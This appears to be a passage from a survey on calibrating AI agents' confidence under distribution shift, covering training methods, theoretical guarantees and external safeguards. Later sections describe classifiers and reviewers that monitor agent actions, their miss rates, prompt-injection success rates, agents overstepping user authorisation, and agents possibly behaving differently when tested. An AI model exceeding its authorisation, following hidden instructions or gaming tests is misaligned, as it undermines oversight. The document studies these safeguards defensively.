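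Ma and colleagues argue that a single reward for accuracy and calibration gives an overconfident model conflicting training signals. In their tests on a set of competition problems, a model trained with RLCR, which uses such a reward, got 33% right, compared with 40% for correctness-only training. Their own method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward only to the confidence number. The model trained with DCPO got 42% right. The size of the conflict is uncertain, because Damani and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that RLCR reduced accuracy little or not at all.

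DCPO's confidence reward can itself encourage miscalibration. The target for each answer is a weighted average of that answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the model's success rate on the question, and the penalty is the absolute gap between the model's stated confidence and that target. Suppose the two have equal weight and the model gets a question right 70% of the time. The target is then 85% for a right answer and 35% for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which of its answers are right, it minimises the average penalty by always stating 85%. If the penalty were the squared gap, it would do best by stating 70%, its actual success rate.

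Ma and colleagues tested the mathematics-trained models on mathematics and the code-trained models on code, so their main results provide little evidence about new domains. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with several methods, then tested it on eight general datasets. Seven of these contain questions about facts or passages of text, and one tests reasoning. This is a large change of subject, though every question still has a known answer. The table also includes ReDoubt, which trains confidence only after the correctness training has finished. The last two columns show the same methods after an extra stage of supervised fine-tuning called CalibSFT.

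| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, unfamiliar | With CalibSFT, mathematics | With CalibSFT, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| DCPO | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The ECE of both RLCR and DCPO more than doubled outside mathematics, so DCPO's separate rewards did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the start of training. Before reinforcement learning, the models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, so a model that rarely states 30% confidence has little chance to learn when 30% would be right. After RLCR training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

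CalibSFT first teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. It samples 50 answers to each training question and sets each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The training data contain equal numbers of answers at each confidence level.

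Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT reduced ECE on unfamiliar data from 0.47 to 0.25, but it also reduced AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy in a new domain while making that confidence less useful for choosing which cases to hand over. Yaldiz and colleagues' main comparison reported only accuracy and ECE, so it could not have shown a drop in AUROC. Adding RLCR after CalibSFT raised AUROC to 0.71.

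Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, has the model state one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer. It adds two penalties to the RLCR reward: one for high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and one for a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right. Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics and tested them on three sets of factual questions and three sets that require more complex reasoning, including HotpotQA and graduate-level science. On these sets, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was 0.16 with RL-ARC and 0.20 with RLCR, but its AUROC was 0.54 with either method, close to chance. Qwen3-8B's ECE was 0.17 with RL-ARC and 0.22 with RLCR, and its AUROC was 0.69 with RL-ARC and 0.66 with RLCR.

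RL-ARC's extra penalties also change which stated confidence earns the most reward. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right maximises its expected reward by stating about 58%. As with the newer image classifiers, this underconfidence may offset part of a later fall in accuracy.

Other methods don't train the model to write its confidence as a number. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model when its correct answers agree with one another and its wrong answers differ, so that agreement can serve as the measure of confidence. It reports that the gains extend to out-of-distribution datasets. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads confidence from the model's output distribution, because stated confidences still cluster on a few values after calibration training.

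### Would the gains reach an agent's real tasks?

These methods need many graded answers. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 HotpotQA questions with 32 attempts at each, or 640,000 answers in total. A program graded each attempt by comparing it with the known answer. For mathematics, they kept only problems with numerical answers because automatic grading was unreliable on the others.

Developers can rarely train an agent by having it repeat its real tasks many times, because a task may take hours and some actions, such as deleting a production database, do too much damage to repeat. They can train on simulated tasks or on programming problems with automatic tests, but the agent's real work is then a new domain. Calibration error can be large even without a change of domain. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a model trained on code with DCPO had an expected calibration error of 0.22 on one set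 of programming problems, compared with 0.39 for a model trained only for correctness.

Using another model as the grader would remove the need for known answers, but Tan and colleagues warn that the grader's errors may carry over into the confidence the agent learns to state. In the reviews described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of wrong work and 92% of correct work. If a grader with those rates reviewed an agent that is right 60% of the time, it would accept 86% of the agent's work. The calibration reward would then teach the agent to state 86% confidence, even though only 60% of its work is correct.

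Late outcomes cause a different problem. If a customer finds a mistake three months after an agent made it, the company may already have replaced the model or changed the task. Outcomes that nobody checks provide no training signal.

Calibration training is most promising for frequent tasks with quick, reliable checks, where developers can train on cases close to the real ones. Hathidara's household agent, for example, learned from its own outcomes in a simulation, but needed new training for a second environment. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju showed that fine-tuning can also teach a model to weigh the harm of an error against the burden of a question, but the model still needs an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. A company could have people check a random sample of the agent's finished work and use their verdicts in training. A few hundred verdicts would be enough to refit a temperature,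 but the experiments with calibration rewards used hundreds of thousands of graded answers.

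## What can be guaranteed when the shift is unknown?

No method can guarantee accurate confidence on new inputs if the old data don't determine the correct answers. A system can still guarantee few errors if it can stop or ask for help. But each such guarantee also requires something beyond the old data, such as unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, recordings of an expert working under those conditions, or a mentor who answers questions.

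When the shift is unknown, training data alone cannot guarantee calibration. Suppose a kitchen robot has learned which plastic and metal bowls are safe to microwave, and it now encounters bowls made of an unfamiliar material. The new bowls could all be safe or all be unsafe. The robot's training data are the same in both cases, so it reports the same confidence. If it is 90% confident that the new bowls are safe, it is right every time in the first case and wrong every time in the second. Even 50% confidence isn't calibrated, because the actual rate is either 100% or 0%. More plastic and metal bowls would not help, and neither would any recalibration, ensemble or training reward that uses only those bowls.

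If the robot asks about every bowl made of the new material, it makes no errors in either world. Learning from data usually works because the real world is more regular than this example, but we have to assume that this regularity holds under the new conditions. Every guarantee in this section depends on a similar assumption.

### Answering only where rival rules agree

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) developed a guarantee based on abstaining, called PQ learning, where P is the old distribution of inputs and Q is the new one. The method uses labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q to produce a classifier and a rule for which inputs to refuse. It assumes that each input's correct answer stays the same, which excludes concept shift, and that the correct classifier belongs to a known class.

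The strictest form of the idea is to answer only when every rule that fits the old data gives the same answer. Such a classifier never makes an error, because the correct rule is one of those that must agree. But it may refuse far too often. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a proof that avoiding all errors while refusing little can take exponentially many examples, even for rules as simple as rectangles and with no shift.

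Their algorithm, Rejectron, instead tolerates a small error rate ε and uses only a few rival rules. It first trains an ordinary classifier, then searches for a rival that gives the same answers on all the old examples but different answers on as many of the new inputs as possible. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the new inputs, Rejectron refuses all the inputs they disagree on and searches again. It stops when no rival disagrees that often on the remaining inputs. Each round removes more than ε of the new inputs, so an ε of 5% allows at most 20 rounds.

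The classifier makes few errors because the correct rule is a possible rival. If the classifier answered more than a fraction ε of the new inputs incorrectly, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs and the search would continue. It refuses few familiar inputs because every rival agreed with it on all the old examples, and a small number of such rivals will seldom disagree with it on fresh examples of the same kind.

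With n examples from each distribution, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The classifier answers at most 2ε of the new inputs wrongly and refuses at most ε of the familiar ones, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of rules can label in every possible way. A linear rule with nine features has a d of 10. With a million examples of each kind and a δ of 5%, ε is about 3.4%, so the classifier answers at most 6.8% of the new inputs wrongly. The bound is useless for large neural networks. At a d of one million, which is small for such a network, even 100 million examples of each kind leave ε above 100%.

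The 6.8% limit on errors is a share of all new inputs, including those the classifier refuses. If it refused 90% of them, up to 68% of its answers could be wrong. An operator setting an escalation threshold needs to know the error rate among those answers, which this guarantee does not directly limit.

The share of new inputs that the classifier refuses has no fixed limit either. If the old and new inputs don't overlap at all, it may refuse everything, as the robot should with its unfamiliar bowls. Overlap can limit refusals. In the previous section's example, no kind of photograph became more than five times as common in the robot's new home, so the classifier would refuse at most 5 × 3.4% = 17% of the photographs there.

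Rejectron needs the unlabelled inputs because a shift can concentrate on the few inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with eight handwritten letters. For each letter, they took one example that a classifier had misread and added 3,000 almost identical copies to the test set. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that learns what to refuse without the new inputs, had an error rate of 77% on this set, compared with 0.8% on another test set that mixed in capital letters absent from training. A simple version of their own approach, which trained a second classifier to recognise new inputs, made few errors and refused few familiar letters on both sets.

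An ensemble is a practical form of the same idea, but Rejectron deliberately looks for a rule that disagrees. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to test whether a shift is harmful.

For an agent, the main difficulty is that Rejectron needs a batch of new inputs before it can select which to refuse, and the first strange input arrives alone. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a later check can still be useful, for example if a cluster of unusual lung scans reveals a new disease. But a later check can't undo an action the agent has already taken.

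The guarantee also weakens if no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule is wrong on 2% of both familiar and new inputs, no method can guarantee both an error rate below 5% on new inputs and a refusal rate below 5% on familiar ones.

### Stopping partway through a task

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to agents that take a sequence of actions. The simplest extension would run Rejectron separately at each step, but the number of recordings it needs grows with the square of the number of steps, so a 50-step task would need 2,500 times as many as a one-step task. The paper's algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this growth by checking whole runs instead of each step separately.

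The algorithm needs two sets of recordings of an expert. The set from the old environment shows the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took, while the set from the new environment shows only the situations. A self-driving car company might get the first set from its own sensor-equipped cars and the second from dashcam footage in a new city. For policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, the algorithm works as follows.

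1. From a known class of policies, keep those that match every action the expert took in the old environment.
2. Choose any one of these as the base policy.
3. On the recordings from the new environment, find the first step at which each of the other policies would act differently from the base policy. Use this to choose a small set of validator policies. On nearly every recording, at least one validator should disagree with the base policy no later than the expert's own policy does.
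4. In use, follow the base policy while every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

In the third step, nobody knows which policy is the expert's, so the validators have to work against any policy that might be. Suppose the expert's policy and 19 validators are random draws from the same pool. By symmetry, the chance that the expert's policy disagrees with the base before any of the 19 validators does is at most 1 in 20. The minimax theorem from game theory then shows that some way of drawing small validator sets achieves this bound against every policy in the pool.

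The resulting bounds don't depend directly on the length of the task, but they still require a lot of data. With a million candidate policies and 160,000 recordings from each environment, one setting of the algorithm gives two limits that hold with 95% probability. The agent stops early in at most 5% of runs in the old environment. In the new one, its average cost before stopping exceeds the expert's by at most 17% of the highest possible cost of a run. These are worst-case limits, so actual performance may be much better.

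The requirement for recordings from the new environment is the hardest to meet. A company can collect footage before entering a new city, but not of events that nobody expects. The main theorem also assumes that the expert's policy is in the known class and that the same expert appears in both environments. Goel and colleagues relax both assumptions, but the resulting limits are weaker.

The basic guarantee covers only harm done before the agent stops, so it excludes the harm a car might do by stopping in a traffic lane. In a second version, the expert takes over when the agent stops, and the guarantee covers harm done during the whole run. Under this version, an alert as late as the one in Uber's test car would count against the agent.

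For policies that choose their actions partly at random, small differences from the validators add up, and the agent stops when the total exceeds a set limit. Goel and colleagues tested this on a simulated lunar lander, using 30 recordings from a windless environment and 30 from a windy one. With a suitable limit, the lander almost never handed over control without wind but often did with wind. Goel and colleagues chose the lander's three validators with a shortcut that the theorem does not cover.

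### Asking a mentor when mistakes are permanent

An agent with no data from the new conditions may still be able to ask a person for help while it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances. If the chance is 99.9% at each step, the overall chance over 1,000 steps is 37%. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

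Their first, negative result is that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. So in the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer about one section doesn't help in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and guessing between two possible actions makes it wrong about half the time there. If each wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 risk of causing catastrophe, about 450,000 wrong actions leave roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

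In a second, positive result, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question fall to zero as the number of steps grows. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that is learnable in the standard theory of online learning, which excludes the example above, where the correct actions follow no pattern. The result also assumes what they call local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The difference in safety is at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L.

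The algorithm learns which candidate policies match the mentor's answers and usually follows those policies. This limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks for help in unfamiliar situations, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

The follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), uses the same kind of rule for agents that must also achieve something. Before acting, the agent looks up past situations in which the mentor told it to take the action it now proposes. If the current situation is further than a set distance from all of them, it asks the mentor. A robot that is about to microwave a bowl would compare it with the bowls its owner has already told it to microwave. A similar bowl that the owner told it not to microwave would not count as support.

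A mentor is necessary because some choices are permanent. In the paper's example, an agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent can't tell which is which until it is too late. With a mentor, and under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, the average reward the agent loses compared with the mentor falls to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

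These shares can fall very slowly. If describing a situation takes k numbers, the limit on the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (2k + 1)/(2k + 2). Ignoring constants, the limit over a million steps is about 3% of steps if k is 1, 53% if k is 10 and 93% if k is 100.

The rule also needs a reliable measure of distance, which feature collapse can undermine. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which nobody has built, and say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The results assume a mentor who always answers and whose policy is safe enough to copy.

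### Prediction sets that adapt to a shift

Conformal prediction replaces a single confidence score with a set of answers that contains the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The kitchen robot in the first section uses such sets to decide when to ask for help.

To build the sets, one scores each labelled case by how badly its right answer fits the model's prediction, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer. With 99 cases, the 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff, and the set for a new input includes every answer that scores no higher. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the set includes the right answer 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

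This argument does not hold under a shift. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) predicted airfoil noise using ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges contained it in 90.2% of ordinary test cases, but in only 82.2% after the mix of airfoils and test conditions changed.

Giving each old case an importance weight restored the rate to 90.8%. Weights estimated from unlabelled new inputs gave 91.0%. The weights depend on the assumptions described in the previous section.

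The new input also gets a weight, and the method treats its score as infinitely bad. If its weight is more than 10% of the total, the cutoff becomes infinite and the set includes every possible answer. For example, this happens when the new input has a weight of 12 and there are 99 old cases with a weight of 1 each. An agent that asks for help whenever its set has several answers would therefore ask about inputs that were very rare in the old data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that this standard method assumes the new distribution does not depend on the training data. That assumption can fail when a model's own choices determine which data it receives next, and the paper extends the guarantee to such cases.

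If the outcome of every decision becomes known, the method can do without any assumption about how the data change. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), the sets grow after each miss and shrink after each success. With a 10% target, the update is

α_next = α + γ × (0.1 − miss)

where α is the miss rate the method currently aims for, γ is the size of the adjustment, and miss is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise. If γ is 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001, so the two balance when one set in ten misses. With α starting at 10%, the actual miss rate is certain to be within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 decisions and within 1 point after 10,000.

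Later methods adjust faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) limits the error over shorter periods without needing to know the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also changes how the method uses past data and keeps the long-run guarantee.

A guarantee on the average miss rate over time does not protect any single critical decision. In 10,000 decisions, a 10% miss rate allows 1,000 misses. If ten of those decisions could each destroy a database, the agent could get all ten wrong and still meet its target. The adjustment can also make a critical miss more likely. After 50 easy successes in a row, α rises from 10% to 15%, which shrinks the sets and makes the agent less likely to ask for help, even if the next decision is dangerous. The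 method enlarges the sets only after a miss, which is too late to prevent the damage from that miss.

The weighted method has a similar weakness, because its rate is an average over inputs. Sets that contain the right answer for 45% of the rarest tenth of inputs and 95% of the rest still reach 90% overall. Ideally, the rate would hold for every individual input, but Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that any method that guarantees this for all distributions must produce ranges of infinite average length. Adaptive conformal prediction also needs the right answer after every decision, which an agent that acts alone often doesn't get.

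### What each guarantee requires

| Method | Data needed | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQ learning | Labelled old inputs and a batch of unlabelled new ones | Correct answers unchanged; correct rule in a known, simple enough class | Few wrong answers on new inputs and few refusals on familiar ones |
| SeqRejectron | Expert's situations and actions in the old environment, and situations in the new one | Expert's policy in a known class; same expert in both environments | Low extra cost before stopping in the new environment; few stops in the old one |
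| Asking a mentor | Mentor's answers during use | Learnable mentor policy; similar situations call for similar actions; reliable distances | Regret and share of steps with a question both fall to zero over time |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Labelled old cases and importance weights, which unlabelled new inputs can supply | Only the inputs change; old and new inputs overlap; accurate weights | Set contains the right answer at the chosen rate, averaged over new inputs |
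| Adaptive conformal prediction | Right answer after every decision | None about how the data change | Share of sets with the right answer approaches the chosen rate over time |

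## Which safeguards do not rely on the agent's own confidence?

An operator can limit the harm from overconfidence without knowing how overconfident an agent is. Software can stop the agent when it receives unfamiliar inputs or block irreversible actions, and people can check a random sample of the work the agent did without asking for help. Each safeguard misses some errors, and most take up people's time.

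### Stopping on unfamiliar inputs

A novelty detector, also called an OOD detector, scores how unusual each input is, and the agent hands over when the score passes a threshold. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which *ReMaD* (2026) describes for trained classifiers. Developers run the training examples through the classifier and record the features from the layer before the output. They average the features of each class to find its centre. They also calculate one covariance matrix for all the classes, which captures how much the features vary around the centres and which ones vary together. For a new input with features f, the detector computes

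(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

for every class, where μ is the class centre and Σ the covariance matrix. The smallest result is the novelty score.

The matrix gives less weight to differences that are common among familiar examples. Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 unit within a class and another, unrelated feature by 5. An input 5 units from the centre on the first feature scores 25, while one 5 units from the centre on the second scores 1.

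*MahaVar* (2026) compares such detectors on small photographs. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images each detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 resemble the training images, while the other two datasets look very different.

| Score | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 73% | 80% | 79% | 80% |
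| Mahalanobis distance | 94% | 96% | 92% | 73% |
| Mahalanobis++, a newer version | 75% | 82% | 58% | 57% |

The newer detector was much better than softmax confidence on images unlike the training data, but slightly worse on images similar to it. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also found that the plain distance performs poorly near the training data, and improved its performance by adjusting the covariance matrix.

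Li and colleagues found that irrelevant features cause part of the problem. When they kept only the features that best separated familiar images from one particular unfamiliar dataset, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the features that worked best for one dataset made detection worse on others, so an operator would have to know in advance which unfamiliar data to expect. Adding softmax confidence to the distance did not consistently improve detection either.

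Even a perfect novelty detector would stop the agent on many inputs the agent could handle. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a detector by whether it catches the model's errors. In their example, a classifier was right on 94% of ordinary photographs, 80% of slightly brightened ones and 38% of the brightest ones. Stopping on every slightly brightened image would prevent 20 errors per 100 images but also discard 80 correct answers. Stopping is worthwhile only if an error is more than about five times as bad as asking a question. The detector would also accept all the ordinary photographs, including the 6% that the classifier got wrong.

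A simpler safeguard is to check whether the system is working in the conditions its designers intended. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this check from novelty detection. For software that finds the runway as an aircraft lands, the conditions might include position, speed and weather. For a coding agent, they might include the programming languages and tools its developers tested. Other software can often read these facts directly, so neither inflated confidence nor feature collapse affects the check. But the check covers only the conditions someone thought to list, and it can miss errors the model makes within them.

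The detector results above come from image classifiers, so they do not show how well a distance score would work on an agent's plans or commands.

### Adding a margin to the threshold

If tests suggest that unfamiliar conditions can inflate an agent's confidence by up to 20 percentage points, the agent should act alone in those conditions only if its reported confidence minus 20 points is still above the threshold. For actions with a 90% threshold, it would have to report more than 110%, which is impossible. The operator should therefore never let it take those actions alone in unfamiliar conditions, whatever confidence it reports.

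| How many times as bad an error is as a question | Usual threshold | Threshold with a 20-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 4 | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 110% |

If an error is R times as bad as asking a question and m is the margin, the agent needs a confidence above 1 − 1/R + m to act alone. No confidence is high enough once m reaches 1/R, so a 20-point margin rules out acting alone whenever an error is at least five times as bad as a question. GPT-5.2-Codex overestimated its chance of success by 38 points on average after finishing hard coding tasks. A margin of that size would rule out acting alone when an error is more than about 2.6 times as bad.

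The margin m is an assumed limit on miscalibration, so it can be too small for an unexpected shift. It also makes the agent ask unnecessary questions when its confidence is accurate. If an error is four times as bad as a question, an agent that is right 90% of the time should act, but the margin would make it ask.

### Checking a random sample of confident actions

Audits of the actions an agent takes alone measure how often it is wrong without relying on its confidence. If people check 300 of these actions at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Brom used the same calculation for escalation thresholds. In general, n checks without an error give an upper limit of about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free checks. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

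This limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample. Suppose 2% of the agent's confident actions involve a new kind of task. A sample of 300 would contain about six of them. Six checks without an error show only that the error rate on the new tasks is below about 39%. An operator who wants a limit of 5% for the new tasks needs to check about 60 of them separately. If the new tasks begin after the audit, the audit provides no direct evidence about them.

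Audits are also slow. At 25 checks a week, 300 checks take 12 weeks, and the company may have replaced the model by then. The result also depends on how many errors the checkers catch. If they catch only half, 300 checks without a detected error put the upper limit on the error rate at about 2% instead of 1%. An operator can estimate how many errors the checkers miss by planting known errors in the sample.

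Because audits come after the fact, they suit actions that people can reverse.

### Limits based on what an action can damage

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. It advises them to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require approval for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting critical records. It also recommends that agents stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain. This escalation is in addition to the required approvals, which apply however confident the agent is.

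IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, recommends requiring approval for irreversible actions, such as payments, and for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also suggests blocking any new kind of action that has no approval policy yet. This last rule is useful under distribution shift because it covers actions nobody foresaw.

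Coding products already apply such limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex runs by default without network access and in a sandbox that restricts which files it can change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code can read files freely, and can edit files inside the project because developers can review those edits through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow them.

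The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a dangerous action. In tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

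A classifier is also a model, so unfamiliar conditions can mislead it too. A sandbox without network access blocks uploads even in unfamiliar conditions. But such a limit depends on people knowing what each permission allows, and the founder of PocketOS did not know that the token could delete data. Limits based on reversibility also let through ordinary mistakes, such as a bug that nobody notices for months. They work only when stopping is safe, which it is not for a robotaxi in a traffic lane.

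### Testing under deliberate shift

Operators can look for these weaknesses before deployment by changing an agent's conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing edge cases beyond typical training conditions and changing the agent's tools, model and access to resources. Testing Yue's email agent with a much larger inbox might have revealed that compaction could remove the instruction to wait.

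Developers can also use such tests to set the margin for the escalation threshold. They could test an agent in ten new conditions, compare its confidence with its success rate in each, and use the largest gap as the margin. With 100 cases per condition, each success rate would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so the largest gap would be partly due to chance. A real shift could still produce a larger gap than any of the ten conditions did.

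Ordinary use contains too few dangerous situations to test a safeguard well. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) therefore used synthetic cases to test the separate agent that reviews Codex's requests to leave its sandbox. The reviewer blocked 90% of the cases in which an agent went too far in trying to help.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the safety company Apollo Research shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. The improved classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This suggests that the improvement carried over to new attacks, although Apollo had designed both sets.

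The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently when they detect a test, so good test results may not carry over to real use.

### The cost in delay and attention

Asking people to approve every action can make their approval a weak safeguard. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while a classifier caught 89%. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

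The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But the decline within sessions is a good reason to ask less often. The form of the question may matter too, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn safeguards off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", a rule that lets the agent run almost anything.

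Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would take much less attention. Using Claude to classify the actions, Anthropic estimated that about 8 in every 1,000 actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. By comparison, a novelty detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs would raise false alarms on 50 of every 1,000 such inputs.

Automated review reduces delays further. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in its coding product, which uses a similar reviewer, have at least one interruption.

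### The case for relying more on the agent's judgement

Fixed limits cover only the dangers that people anticipated, but a capable agent may notice that a permitted action would do harm in a particular case. Anthropic argues that training models to recognise their own uncertainty complements external safeguards. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

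External checks may also add less as models improve. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, the newest Claude models followed malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other content in 0.09% of attempts without a permission check and 0% with one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, automated review reduced the rate from 19% to 6%. But the test's designers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and resisting an attack is a different skill from knowing when unfamiliar work has gone wrong.

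Trębacz and colleagues want agents to eventually have the same permissions as employees, but say today's agents are not ready. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing autonomy in stages and reducing it again after failures. For example, a company could let an agent change test systems alone, audit 300 of those changes, and then allow it to make reversible changes to live systems. If the model or tools changed, the company could return the agent to the test systems and repeat the audit.
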